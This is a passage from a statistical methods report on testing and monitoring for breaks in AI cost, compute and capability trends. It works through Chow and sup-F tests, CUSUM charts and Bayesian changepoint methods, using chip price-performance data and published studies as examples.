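2. Draw n residuals at random, allowing repeats, and add them to the fitted values to make an artificial series.
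3. Fit a new line to that series and record its slope. For a prediction interval, also extend the new line to the future date and add one more randomly drawn residual.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Resampling residuals doesn't require assuming normal errors, which helps if a few models are extreme outliers. But drawing the residuals one at a time destroys any serial correlation, so the interval for chip sales would be too narrow by about as much as the one from the uncorrected formula.

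A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive residuals, which keeps the correlation within each run. For the 14 quarters, an analyst could draw four blocks at random from the 11 possible blocks of four consecutive quarters, join them and cut the result to 14 quarters. The blocks should be longer than the correlation usually lasts, but the longer they are, the fewer there are to draw from. Fourteen quarters contain only three blocks of four that don't overlap, so the resulting interval would itself be very uncertain.

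Resampling can't correct a badly chosen model. Chatfield cites a study of growth curves in which the bootstrap intervals were "far too narrow". With so few observations, it is worth also calculating the interval by formula and treating a large disagreement between the two as a warning.

### Ordinary causes of large misses

New chip generations make price-performance rise in steps. Based on the launch prices and 16-bit speeds in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, performance per dollar rose 3.3× in the 21 months from Nvidia's P100 to its V100, and 1.9× in the next 26 months, from the V100 to the A100. A launch-price series for Nvidia's best chip is flat between launches. If a new generation arrives every two years and doubles performance per dollar, the series will be a factor of 1.4 above its trend just after a launch and a factor of 1.4 below it just before the next. Measuring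 growth from one launch to another keeps these swings from distorting the growth rate. The baseline period should cover at least two generations so that the scatter includes the steps.

Record-setting training runs also arrive at irregular intervals. In Epoch AI's cost data, no model exceeded Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute for 19 months. By June 2025, a trend line starting at Gemini and rising 5× a year was 11 times higher than the largest run in the data. Grok 4 arrived a month later and reduced that ratio to 1.3. If record-setting models appeared at random, once a year on average, about one wait in five would last 19 months or more. A long wait is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown, and the next record may remove that evidence.

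A price war can produce two apparent breaks in the price trend while the cost of serving a model keeps falling steadily. Suppose prices normally fall 5× a year, but one year competition also cuts providers' margins enough to halve their prices. Prices will fall 10× that year. If margins recover the following year and prices return to the old trend, prices will fall only 2.5×. An analyst looking at those two years alone would see an acceleration and then a sharp slowdown.

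Customers can also move between product tiers. If a provider sells a large model for $10 per million tokens and a small one for $1, and half of all tokens go to each, the average price is $5.50. If the small model's share then rises to 70%, the average falls 33% to $3.70, although neither price has changed. A series that follows "the most popular model" would drop from $10 to $1 once the small model became the more popular of the two. Tracking each tier separately, or averaging their prices with fixed shares, shows whether prices fell or customers switched.

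## Testing past data for a break

Once a series has several points on either side of a suspected break, an analyst can test whether two trend lines fit it better than one. Two lines always fit at least as well because they have more parameters, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The required improvement depends on what the analyst knew about the date of the break before looking at the data.

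### A date fixed in advance

The oldest test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, is for a date that the analyst already has in mind:

1. Fit one log-linear trend to all n observations and add up the squared residuals. Call the total RSS₁.
2. Fit one trend to the observations before the date and another to those after it, and add up all the squared residuals. Call this total RSS₂.
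3. Calculate F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2) / (RSS₂ / (n − 4)).

The 2 counts the extra coefficients (a second level and a second slope), and n − 4 is the number of observations minus the four coefficients of the two lines. If the errors are independent and normal with constant variance, the probability of an F at least this large without a break is

p = (RSS₂ / RSS₁)^((n − 4)/2)

Chip price-performance is a good worked example because the series is short and seems to bend. The second column below, from Epoch AI's sales and spending table, gives the computing performance per dollar of all the chips sold in each quarter, on a scale where an H100 at its 2025 price is 1. The other columns show the results of fitting two lines to the series, with the first line ending in that quarter. All residuals are in natural logarithms.

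| Quarter | Performance per dollar | RSS₂ | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q1 | 0.92 | | |
| 2023 Q2 | 0.87 | | |
| 2023 Q3 | 0.87 | 0.062 | 11.2 |
| 2023 Q4 | 0.89 | 0.041 | 19.0 |
| 2024 Q1 | 0.94 | 0.029 | 29.0 |
| 2024 Q2 | 0.98 | 0.028 | 29.0 |
| 2024 Q3 | 1.03 | 0.024 | 35.0 |
| 2024 Q4 | 1.29 | 0.048 | 15.5 |
| 2025 Q1 | 1.60 | 0.102 | 5.2 |
| 2025 Q2 | 1.96 | | |
| 2025 Q3 | 2.27 | | |
| 2025 Q4 | 2.32 | | |

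A single line fitted to the whole series gives growth of 49% a year, with an RSS₁ of 0.235 and a typical quarterly error of 17%. Splitting the series after the third quarter of 2024 gives growth of 10% a year before the split and 84% after it, and reduces the typical error to 6%. The F statistic is 35, and p is about 0.0001.

That p-value is correct only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at these data. For example, an analyst could use it if they had written in early 2024 that the trend would change once Nvidia's Blackwell chips began selling, but not if they chose to test late 2024 because they saw the chart bend there.

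### When the data pick the date

An analyst who chooses the break date by eye is still searching across many dates. Random scatter makes some dates in any series look like turning points, and the analyst picks the most convincing one. Testing that date as if it had been fixed in advance would produce a "significant" break at the 5% level more than a third of the time in a long series with no break.

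The remedy is to do the search openly. The analyst calculates F for every allowed date, takes the largest value (the sup-F), and compares it with how large the largest value tends to get when there is no break. Andrews (2003), in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point*, tabulates the thresholds. His statistic is F times the number of coefficients that may change, so for two lines the published values have to be halved:

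| Dates searched | 5% threshold for F | 1% threshold for F |
|---|---|---|
| One date | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Middle half of the series | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| Middle 70% | 5.9 | 7.8 |
| Middle 90% | 6.4 | 8.3 |

(The 2003 table replaces one from 1993, in which the values for eight coefficients were too small. Tests that should have given false alarms 5% of the time gave them 8.4% of the time.)

The usual advice is to search the middle 70% of the series, because estimates near either end use very few observations. In a series of 12 quarters, that range would allow segments of two points, which a line always fits perfectly. Requiring at least three points on each side leaves seven possible break dates, in the middle half of the series. The largest F statistic among them is 35, far above the 1% threshold of 7.3.

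However, the thresholds are for long series, and short series without a break exceed them too often. In *Structural Breaks*, Hansen (2012) tested quarterly data on US output from 1960 to 2011. The theory for long series gave a p-value of 0.008. When he simulated the test on artificial data without a break, the p-value rose to 0.106, so the break was no longer statistically significant. His model had seven coefficients, so it could overfit more easily than a straight line, but it also had about 200 observations instead of 12.

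With 12 quarters, the chance that the largest of the seven F values exceeds a given level is at most seven times the chance that a single one does. This bound puts the p-value for the price-performance series below 0.0008 and gives a cautious 5% threshold of F = 9.8. The true threshold is somewhat lower because F values for neighbouring dates tend to rise and fall together.

A trend line also violates an assumption behind the published thresholds. According to Hansen, they assume that the explanatory variable keeps the same distribution throughout, but calendar time always increases. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, found that the thresholds also perform poorly when an explanatory variable is highly persistent or the size of the errors changes over time. They recommend a "wild" bootstrap, which gives each residual a random sign or weight but keeps it at its original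 date, so that noisy periods stay noisy. For a series of this length, simulating the whole search is easy and better than using any table.

### Joined and separate lines

The two lines in Chow's test needn't meet at the break. In the price-performance series, the second line starts 33% above the first line extended to the fourth quarter of 2024, so the fit includes both a level shift and a slope change.

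Joined lines meet at the break, so they don't allow for a jump there. The best fit here puts the break in the second quarter of 2024, with growth of 6% a year before it and 94% a year after it. These rates are close to Epoch AI's. Separate lines fitted to the same data give 10% and 84%, so a published growth rate "after the break" means little unless the author says which kind of lines they fitted.

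Separate lines suit quantities that can jump, such as list prices, while joined lines suit quantities that accumulate, such as the total stock of chips, which can grow faster from one quarter to the next but can't jump. When either is possible, separate lines are safer for a test, because joined lines can make a pure level shift look like a change in slope. Joined lines also add only one coefficient to test, so they need the thresholds for one coefficient, not the ones above.

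### Several breaks

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to any number of breaks. Trying every combination of dates soon takes too long as the number of breaks grows. A series of 100 quarters has about 157,000 ways to place three breaks, but only about 5,000 segments. Bai and Perron's algorithm calculates the sum of squared residuals for each segment once, then finds the combination of segments with the lowest total. The analyst can test the hypothesis of no breaks against that of several, or add breaks one at a time until another no longer improves the fit significantly.

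Testing for one break at a time can mislead, as the price-performance series shows. Splitting the first seven quarters again, after the third quarter of 2023, gives F = 18.9, with p about 0.04 after correcting for the two dates tried. By the usual rule there is a second break, from a fall of 11% a year to growth of 21%. But the two lines use four coefficients to fit seven data points. Part of the difference also comes from Epoch AI's assumption that the H100's price drops once a year, which raises its performance per dollar from 0.82 to 0.89 on 1 January 2024.

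Tests can report false breaks even in longer series. Cai and Zhou (2026), in *Recursive Multiple Change Point Detection of Nonstationary Time Series*, simulated series of 500 observations with a single real break, in noise whose size and pattern changed over time. Two widely used methods, PELT and wild binary segmentation, reported averages of 117 and 17 breaks. A method based on Bai's earlier work averaged 2.1. Their own method averaged 1.5, and found the real break with no false ones in 58% of the series. All the methods did reasonably well when the noise was independent and even, so a method's results on such data are a poor guide to how it will do on real costs.

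### Comparing models instead of testing

A test can only reject one straight line. An information criterion instead scores several descriptions of the data and charges each for its complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = n × ln(RSS/n) + q × ln n

where q is the number of quantities estimated from the data, including any break dates. The corrected Akaike criterion (AICc) charges much more for complexity when the series is short. Lower scores are better for both.

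| Description of the 12 quarters | RSS | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 0.235 | −42.2 | −38.2 |
| One line with persistent errors | not comparable | −50.4 | −44.1 |
| Smooth curve (a quadratic) | 0.051 | −58.0 | −51.7 |
| Two joined lines | 0.029 | −62.4 | −52.3 |
| Two separate lines | 0.024 | −62.1 | −45.7 |
| Three separate lines | 0.016 | −59.6 | 28.5 |

Both criteria reject the single line and the second break, but they differ on how sudden the change was. On BIC, a break scores about four points better than a smooth curve, which is fairly strong evidence for a break. On AICc, joined lines score only 0.6 points better than the curve, which is no evidence. Twelve quarters of data are enough to show that growth sped up, but not that it did so at one particular moment.

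Climate researchers have used this approach for years, because moving a weather station or replacing an instrument creates false jumps in temperature records. *An MDL approach to the climate segmentation problem* (2010) chooses the number and dates of breaks by minimum description length, which favors the model that minimizes the total information needed to record both the model and the data. *Changepoint Detection* (2021) compares several models of temperatures in central England and warns that small changes in the assumptions can change the result. Scores can also be compared only between models whose errors show no systematic pattern. Li (2004) found this for a related criterion in *A Quasi-Bayesian Analysis of Structural Breaks*, when dating breaks in China's output and productivity.

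A Bayesian change-point model gives a probability for each possible break date instead of only the best date. If a break occurred, each of the seven dates was equally likely beforehand, the errors are independent, and the analyst has no prior view of the levels and slopes, then each date's weight is roughly RSS₂^−4, ignoring a small adjustment for the lengths of the segments. For the price-performance series, the probability is 45% for a break after the third quarter of 2024, 23% for a break after the second quarter, 23% for a break after the first, and 9% for the other four dates together. The three 2024 dates total 91%, so it is much safer to claim that the break came some time in 2024 than that it came after the third quarter.

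Other methods for dating a break can give very different results. In Hansen's output data, the best estimate of the break date was the end of 1980. One method gave a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982, while another gave an interval from the second quarter of 1981 to 2011, which excludes that estimate. Hansen recommends calculating both intervals. When they differ this much, the break is probably weak or absent.

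### Persistent errors and breaks look alike

All the p values so far assume independent errors. The residuals from the single price-performance line have a correlation of 0.65 from one quarter to the next, which violates that assumption badly. But the residuals from the two separate lines have a correlation of about −0.05, so the strong correlation appears only if the analyst fits one line.

Rainfall data show the same ambiguity. *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints* (2021) studies the ratio of annual precipitation in two Massachusetts cities, New Bedford and Boston. The estimated correlation between neighbouring years is 0.547 if the analyst ignores three apparent breaks and 0.273 after allowing for them. Persistent errors keep a series above or below its trend for long stretches that look like breaks, and fitting one line to a series with real breaks leaves residuals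 that look persistent.

Whether the model allows for serial correlation can decide whether a test finds a break. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) finds that, once the model does, the evidence isn't yet strong enough to show any speedup in global warming after the one in the 1970s, though some climate researchers think there was another around 2015.

For price-performance, a rough correction divides F by (1 + 0.65)/(1 − 0.65) = 4.7, the factor by which the persistence reduces the effective number of observations. This lowers F from 35 to 7.4, which is right at the 1% threshold for long series but below the cautious 5% threshold of 9.8. The correction is probably too large, since a real break would itself have produced much of the correlation.

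A better check is to repeat the test with a random walk as the baseline. The analyst then tests whether the average quarterly change in the logarithm is different after some date. The best date is again the third quarter of 2024. Price-performance rose by an average of 2% per quarter up to then and 18% afterwards, and F is 13.5. Only one coefficient changes in this test, so the 1% threshold for long series is 11.3. The cautious correction for trying six dates gives p ≈ 0.03. (The agreement on the date is reassuring, because picking the date with the smallest squared residuals is the standard method only for errors that fade. Harvey and Leybourne (2013), in *Break Date Estimation for Models with Deterministic Structural Change*, look for methods that work when the analyst doesn't know whether they do.)

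The break therefore still appears under both baselines, but the evidence for it is far weaker than p = 0.0001 suggested. I think the break is probably real, and the chip data show what it was.

### A changeover to Blackwell, not a new long-run rate

Blackwell chips made up 0% of spending in the third quarter of 2024, then 20%, 47%, 60%, 72% and 79% in the next five quarters. Average price-performance rose by 25%, 24%, 22%, 16% and 2.5% in those five quarters. It grew quickly while buyers were switching to Blackwell and almost stopped growing once most had switched. The last quarter's 2.5% rise is equivalent to 10% a year, the same rate as before the break.

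Individual chips' performance per dollar barely changed over the period. The GB200's went from 1.72 to 1.76 and the GB300's from 2.30 to 2.33, while the H100's rose from 0.90 to 1.00 because of the assumed price cuts. The average for all chips at the end of 2025 was 2.32, so even if all remaining spending had moved to the GB300, the average would have risen by less than 1%. Extending the second line for another year gives 4.6, about twice the GB300's figure. Only a new generation of chips could reach that, and its timing and price don't depend on the slope of this line.

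The test correctly showed that a single straight line fits these 12 quarters badly. It can't distinguish a permanent change in the growth rate from one of a series of recurring steps, because the data contain only one step. If a technology advances every two years or so, a three-year window will nearly always include a changeover, and a good test will nearly always detect it.

The choice of window can also hide the break. A single line fitted to the first eight quarters gives growth of 19% a year, and one fitted to the last eight gives 83%, although the two windows share four quarters. Within the last eight quarters, the largest F is only 3.0, because too little of the slow period remains for comparison. An analyst who started the series in January 2024 would have found fast, steady growth and no break.

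These results also depend on which number format Epoch AI uses to measure the GB300. If the GB300's value is 1.53, based on its 8-bit speed, F drops from 35 to 19 and growth after the break drops from 84% to 46% a year. The break remains, but the average is then flat at about 1.9 in the second half of 2025.

### Curves that pass for breaks

Gradual slowing can also produce a large F, so the F test alone can suggest a sudden break that never happened. For the invented "gradual curvature" series from the start of this report, the test gives F = 33 for a break after year 3, with growth falling from 3.5× to 1.7× a year. A quadratic fitted to the same seven points has a quarter of the break model's sum of squared residuals and uses one fewer coefficient.

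The choice between a line and a curve matters most for forecasts of AI capability. METR's data on time horizons, the length of task that AI agents can complete, seem to follow an exponential trend. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) instead fits an S-shaped logistic curve to 15 leading models. Such a curve starts out exponential, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. The fitted curve passed its inflection point, where absolute growth is fastest, on 6 June 2025. On a log scale, a logistic curve's growth rate has fallen to half its initial value by the inflection point, so a test that fits two lines would probably report a break before then.

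The S-curve's lower error is weak evidence that progress was levelling off. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the two were fitted differently. METR chose its line to minimise errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself and then used those errors as the score. That score depends almost entirely on the few models with the longest horizons. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they measured the fit on the same data they used to choose the curve. They present the result as a plausible alternative, to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and it does show that.

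New data can settle this better than fitting more curves to the existing data. A logistic curve never rises above twice its height at the inflection point, so one model with a horizon clearly above that limit would rule out this particular curve. Ge and colleagues used data up to November 2025.

They also propose a model in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In this model, the first inflection falls in November 2024 and the second in June 2026. Successive S-curves can look like a single exponential for a long time, as they do with chip generations. A bend then shows that one curve is flattening, but the long-run trend may continue if another curve is about to start.

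### A scan that reports its own uncertainty

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models design experiments and interpret the results. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent carries out the experiments. For each model, they calculated a compute multiplier, which is how much less computing time the model needs than the best human expert to reach the same score. They also calculated a performance multiplier, which compares final scores and ignores the time taken.

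They then searched for a break across 17 frontier models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, fitting separate lines at every release date with at least three models on each side. To see how large F gets by chance, they repeated the search on 3,000 artificial series resampled from the residuals of a single line:

| Measure | Largest F | p | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | 26.5 | below 0.001 | Break at GPT-5.2, December 2025 |
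| Performance multiplier | 7.2 | 0.12 | No significant break |

The second row shows why the simulation was worth doing. F = 7.2 would have given p ≈ 0.01 if the date had been fixed in advance, and it is also above the 5% threshold in Andrews's table. Jaffe and Sherburn did not report a second break, although they could have done so using either method.

They also include the uncertainty about the break's date in their estimate of the growth rate. The compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it. When they resampled tasks and runs and searched for the date again each time, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in only 48% of the samples and on GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The resulting 95% interval for the new doubling time is 1.7 to 5.0 months, compared with 2.3 to 4.8 months if the date is held fixed. The wider interval still lies entirely below the interval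 for the old doubling time, 6.6 to 54 months, but it corresponds to annual growth of anywhere from about 5× to more than 100×.

The break also does not depend on one or two models. It appeared in at least 91% of samples under almost every change to the method, and in 82% without the two newest models. Joining the lines hardly changed the doubling time.

In this test, as in any test against a straight line, a smooth acceleration can look like a break. Either would produce the pattern found here, with residuals from the single line positive at both ends and negative in the middle. The models also all attempted the same eight tasks, so an unusual task would push many points in the same direction. The performance multiplier doubled about every 15 months throughout, so the finding is that models reached a given score faster, not that their best results began improving faster.

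### A checklist for published claims

1. **What changed?** *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for researchers who study ozone trends, points out that "change point" can mean a change in the average, the trend or the variability. A claim should say which.
2. **When did the author choose the date?** If it was after seeing the data, look for a sup-F threshold or a simulated search. Ask how many series the author searched as well. Twenty unrelated series without a break will produce about one false alarm at the 5% level.
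3. **How many points lie on the shorter side?** With three or four, remove the newest one and see whether the break remains.
4. **Do the errors persist?** Ask for the correlation between neighbouring residuals both with and without the break. If only the second is high, the data can't separate a break from persistence, and the claim needs support from outside the series.
5. **Did the author try a smooth curve?** A large F compared with a straight line is no answer to this. The curve and the break need scores on the same scale, from fits that minimise the same kind of error.
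6. **Does the window cover more than one product cycle?** Move the start by a year in each direction.
7. **How uncertain are the date and the new growth rate?** An interval for the new rate that takes the date as known is too narrow.
8. **Is the break large enough to change a forecast?** Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, found that breaks that matter for forecasting are much rarer in economic data than the usual tests suggest. Ignoring a small break can give better forecasts, because the longer series makes up for the slightly wrong slope.
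9. **Does a related series show it too?** If no known event explains a break, the ozone guidance recommends checking nearby measuring stations. For a break in chip sales, the nearest equivalents are the manufacturers' shipments and the buyers' capital spending.

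## Watching for a break as new data arrive

The tests for past data assume that they are run once, on a fixed dataset. Anyone tracking AI costs will want to test again after every release, and each test is another chance for random scatter to cause a false alarm. Suppose an analyst tests at the 5% level, after every new model, whether costs have on average deviated from a known trend since monitoring began. If the trend hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after the first test, 14% after five and 25% after twenty, which would take four years at five models a year.

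The chance of a false alarm keeps rising as the test is repeated. *Monitoring Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that repeating a one-time test whenever new data arrive will eventually signal a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because the ordinary threshold for a sum of n random errors grows with √n, and a random sum sooner or later exceeds any fixed multiple of √n.

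### Adding up the misses

The oldest remedy is the cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories still use to monitor production. To watch for a slowdown in costs:

1. Fix the old trend and its scatter, and stop refitting them.
2. For each new model, calculate z, the error in the logarithm of its cost divided by the scatter. A model below the trend has a negative z.
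3. Update the running total: new total = max(0, old total − z − k).
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold h.

The allowance k pulls the total back towards zero while the trend holds, so only a sustained shortfall can build it up. The best k is half the shift the analyst wants to catch, measured in units of the scatter. The course notes *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) tabulate the threshold h by k and by the average interval between false alarms. With k = 0.5, a threshold of 2.85 gives one false alarm per 100 observations on average, and 3.50 gives one per 200.

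In this invented series, the trend starts at $100 million and rises by 0.1 OOM per model, with a scatter of 0.3 OOM. From the fifth model on, costs vary around roughly half the trend value, a level shift about equal to the scatter.

| Model | Cost ($ million) | Trend ($ million) | z | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 100 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 90 | 126 | −0.49 | 0 |
| 3 | 240 | 158 | 0.60 | 0 |
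| 4 | 170 | 200 | −0.23 | 0 |
| 5 | 100 | 251 | −1.33 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 220 | 316 | −0.53 | 0.86 |
| 7 | 150 | 398 | −1.41 | 1.77 |
| 8 | 350 | 501 | −0.52 | 1.79 |
| 9 | 190 | 631 | −1.74 | 3.03 |

The total passes 2.85 at the ninth model, although each of the nine costs is inside the 95% range for a single model. The chart also gives an estimate of when the break began, usually the first observation after the total was last zero, which here is model 5. The average z since then is −1.11, which corresponds to a cost lower than the trend by a factor of 2.1. Estimates of the shift made at the time of an alarm tend to be too large, because an alarm is more likely when random scatter adds to the shift.

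A CUSUM chart is much better at detecting small lasting shifts than a rule that reacts to single extreme values. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a rule that signals when one observation is more than three standard deviations from the target takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. A two-sided CUSUM with a threshold of h = 5 takes about 10 and gives fewer false alarms. For a shift of three standard deviations, the single-observation rule is slightly faster (2.0 observations against 2.6), so factories often run both.

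The chapter also describes a "head start", in which the total begins at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the interval between false alarms only drops from 465 to 430. The benefit disappears once the total returns to zero, so a head start suits an analyst who starts monitoring because they already suspect a break.

One very small training run with z = −4 would add 3.5 to the chart's total and raise an alarm by itself. Treating any z below −2 as −2 prevents this, because a single model can then add at most 1.5.

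Serial correlation is harder to deal with. In an example from Bourazas, a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors shortens the interval between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. Quarterly chip sales have about that much correlation around a straight-line trend. The standard remedy is to forecast each quarter from the one before as well as from the trend, and chart the errors of those forecasts. But after a lasting shift, the forecasts partly adapt to the new level. With a correlation of 0.5, only half of the shift shows up in the errors after the first quarter, so detection takes longer.

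### A probability of a break after every release

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, calculate a probability instead of a running total. Their method tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value. In the simplest version, a break is equally likely at any time, with a chance of 1/λ per observation. When a new observation arrives:

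1. For each possible run length, calculate how probable the observation was, given only the earlier data in that run.
2. Multiply this by the run's previous probability and by 1 − 1/λ. The result is the weight for the run continuing.
3. Multiply the same two probabilities by 1/λ instead, and add up the results for all runs. This is the weight for a new run.
4. Divide every weight by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

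A simplified version for the invented cost series allows at most one break, treats the old trend as known, and gives the size of the shift a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. If the analyst expects a break every 20 models, the probability that one has occurred is 36% after the eighth model and 59% after the ninth. The probability after the ninth model would be 33% if the analyst expected a break every 50 models, and 83% if they expected one every 20 and knew in advance that any break would halve costs.

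The same nine costs can therefore give a probability of a break anywhere from one in three to more than four in five, depending on assumptions that an analyst can't check against the data. Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on much longer series, such as 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well. With only five models a year, an analyst should publish the probability for several values of λ.

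The original method also assumes that observations within a segment (the data between two breaks) are independent draws from one distribution, which is false for costs that rise every year. Applying the method to errors from the old trend, instead of to the costs themselves, solves this for a level shift. After a slope change, the errors keep growing, so each segment needs its own trend line. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) fits a separate parametric model to each segment and allows for outliers, which would help with a single unusually small training run.

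### A limit on false alarms over the whole life of the monitor

A CUSUM chart with a fixed threshold will also give a false alarm eventually, although the analyst chooses how often. Chu and colleagues developed procedures that limit the chance of ever giving one. Otto and Breitung (2020), in *Backward CUSUM for Testing and Monitoring Structural Change*, give the boundary for the version based on cumulative sums. After T baseline observations, the monitor adds up the standardized forecast errors without resetting the sum to zero, and raises an alarm if its absolute value exceeds

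√(t × (ln(t/T) + 2 ln(1/α)))

where t counts all observations, including the baseline, and α is the lifetime chance of a false alarm.

With 20 baseline models, α = 5% and a scatter of 0.3 OOM, five new models would have to be off the trend by a factor of 5.6 on average to raise an alarm. For ten new models the factor is 2.6, and for twenty it is 1.8. In the invented series, the errors add up to −5.3 by the ninth model, while the boundary is at 13.6, so the lifetime guarantee would have delayed the alarm considerably.

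Otto and Breitung attribute part of this delay to errors from before the break, which add noise but no information about the break. They add up the errors backwards from the newest one, repeat this as each observation arrives, and find a much shorter delay. They also weight the errors by the explanatory variables, because a plain sum can miss breaks that leave the average level unchanged. Their thresholds, like the published ones for past data, don't strictly apply to a trend line, so simulating the thresholds is safer.

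An analyst can get an answer sooner by testing a specific claim. Suppose someone says that growth in training compute halved on a given date, from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM a year. The claim predicts a shortfall d for each later model, equal to 0.35 times the years since that date. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, the analyst adds

(d × actual shortfall − d²/2) / scatter²

to a running score after each model. They accept the claim if the score reaches ln(0.80/0.05) = 2.8 and reject it if it falls to ln(0.20/0.95) = −1.6. This keeps the chance of accepting a false claim near 5% and the chance of accepting a true one near 80%, however many times the analyst looks. With five models a year and a scatter of 0.3 OOM, the expected score under a true claim reaches 2.8 after six or seven models.

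### The Rosetta Stone simulation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tests how quickly a monitor could detect a faster growth rate. The paper studies capability rather than cost, but the statistical task is the same. It combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which the best models have improved by about 0.55 units a year.

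They simulated models whose capabilities rose along a straight line and then suddenly rose faster, while new benchmarks became harder at a steady rate. They turned these into benchmark scores and had their method reconstruct the capabilities from the scores alone. Then they fitted two lines to the frontier models, with the break at the date that best fit the data, and counted an acceleration as detected if the second slope exceeded the first by more than a set ratio.

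When growth doubled for all models under moderate noise, the method detected it within 2 to 3 months. Noise had the largest effect. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration hardly mattered, which surprised the researchers. (The main text describes accelerations of 2×, 4× and 8×, while the appendix lists 2.5× and 5×, so it isn't clear exactly which settings produced these results.)

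The method also found accelerations in data that had none. Its false-positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. If one monitored period in five contained a real acceleration and the method caught 90% of those, only 37% of its detections would be real. One likely reason is that the rule compares two slopes without accounting for their uncertainty. A slope fitted to a few months of data can easily be double the old one by chance.

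On real scores, the method estimated a break in April 2024, with growth rising from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is a factor of 1.95, just under the threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. If the true increase equals the threshold, any single check will miss it about half the time. When sparser data from before 2023 were included, the factor fell to about 1.7 and the estimated break moved to mid-2024.

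Ho and colleagues call their detection method "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that methods from sequential testing might do better. They recommend using their own method alongside other evidence to flag possible accelerations for further investigation, which seems right given its false-positive rate.

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) also tests a detector on artificial data and reports a lower false-positive rate, 5% to 15%, with 85% to 95% true positives. The lower rate is less useful than it looks because the paper defines superexponential growth by a positive third derivative, which ordinary exponential growth also has. The detector therefore does not test whether a growth rate has changed.

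### How long a halving of compute growth could go unnoticed

The delay of 2 to 3 months doesn't apply to training compute, because the simulation had far more data than there is for compute. Its example settings include 600 models over ten years and noise of only 0.05 capability units. A more realistic assumption for compute is five frontier models a year with a scatter of 0.3 OOM. The 12 models from GPT-4 to Grok 4 that ranked in the top five at release arrived at about that rate, with a scatter of 0.37 OOM.

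Suppose growth halves from 0.70 to 0.35 OOM a year, and the analyst knows the old trend, the scatter and the date of the break. After t years, the average shortfall is 0.35t OOM. For a two-sided 5% test to have 80% detection power, the sum of the squared shortfalls, divided by the squared scatter, must reach (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.85. With N models a year and a change in growth of Δ, this takes

T = (3 × 7.85 × scatter² / (N × Δ²))^(1/3) years

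if the new line has to start where the old one ended. For these assumptions, T is 1.5 years. By then compute is already 3.4 times below the old trend.

If the new line can start at any level, the analyst has to show that growth changed, not just that compute dropped once. The 3 in the formula then becomes 12, which increases the wait to 2.4 years. An analyst who only wants to know whether anything has changed, level or slope, can test both together and needs about 1.6 years.

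The formula also explains most of the difference from the Rosetta Stone result. With 60 models a year, a scatter of 0.05 and growth that rises by 0.35 units a year, it gives 2.4 months.

| Change to the assumptions | Years if the new line must join the old one | Years if it can start anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Ten models a year | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Two models a year | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Scatter of 0.15 OOM | 1.0 | 1.5 |
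| Growth stops completely | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Old trend estimated from five years of data | 2.2 | 2.5 |

Because of the cube root, doubling the number of models shortens the wait by only 21%, while halving the scatter shortens it by 37%. Better estimates of each model's compute would shorten the wait only to the extent that estimation errors cause the scatter. Publication delays add to all these waiting times.

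These are waits for a single test at a date fixed in advance. The CUSUM chart with k = 0.5 and h = 2.85 can be used without knowing when the break happened. After the same halving of growth, it raises an alarm after about six models on average, or 1.2 years. The chance of an alarm is about 77% within seven models and 90% within eight. The chart can match the single test because it tests only for slowdowns and allows more false alarms, with about a 7% chance of one over seven models. The manual *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024) documents free software that calculates such delays when the average error drifts, as it does after a slope change.

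Quarterly chip sales look like a faster indicator, since they scatter only 0.083 OOM around a straight line. If their growth halved from 0.40 to 0.20 OOM a year, detecting the change would take one year by the formula, assuming independent errors. Allowing for the correlation of 0.5 between errors in neighbouring quarters raises this to about a year and a half.

If sales instead follow a random walk with drift, the break lowers the average quarterly change from 0.10 to 0.05 OOM, while individual changes scatter by 0.076 OOM. It then takes 18 quarters, or four and a half years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the break. Chip data therefore shorten the wait only if sales tend to return to a fixed trend line, which is doubtful.

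### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

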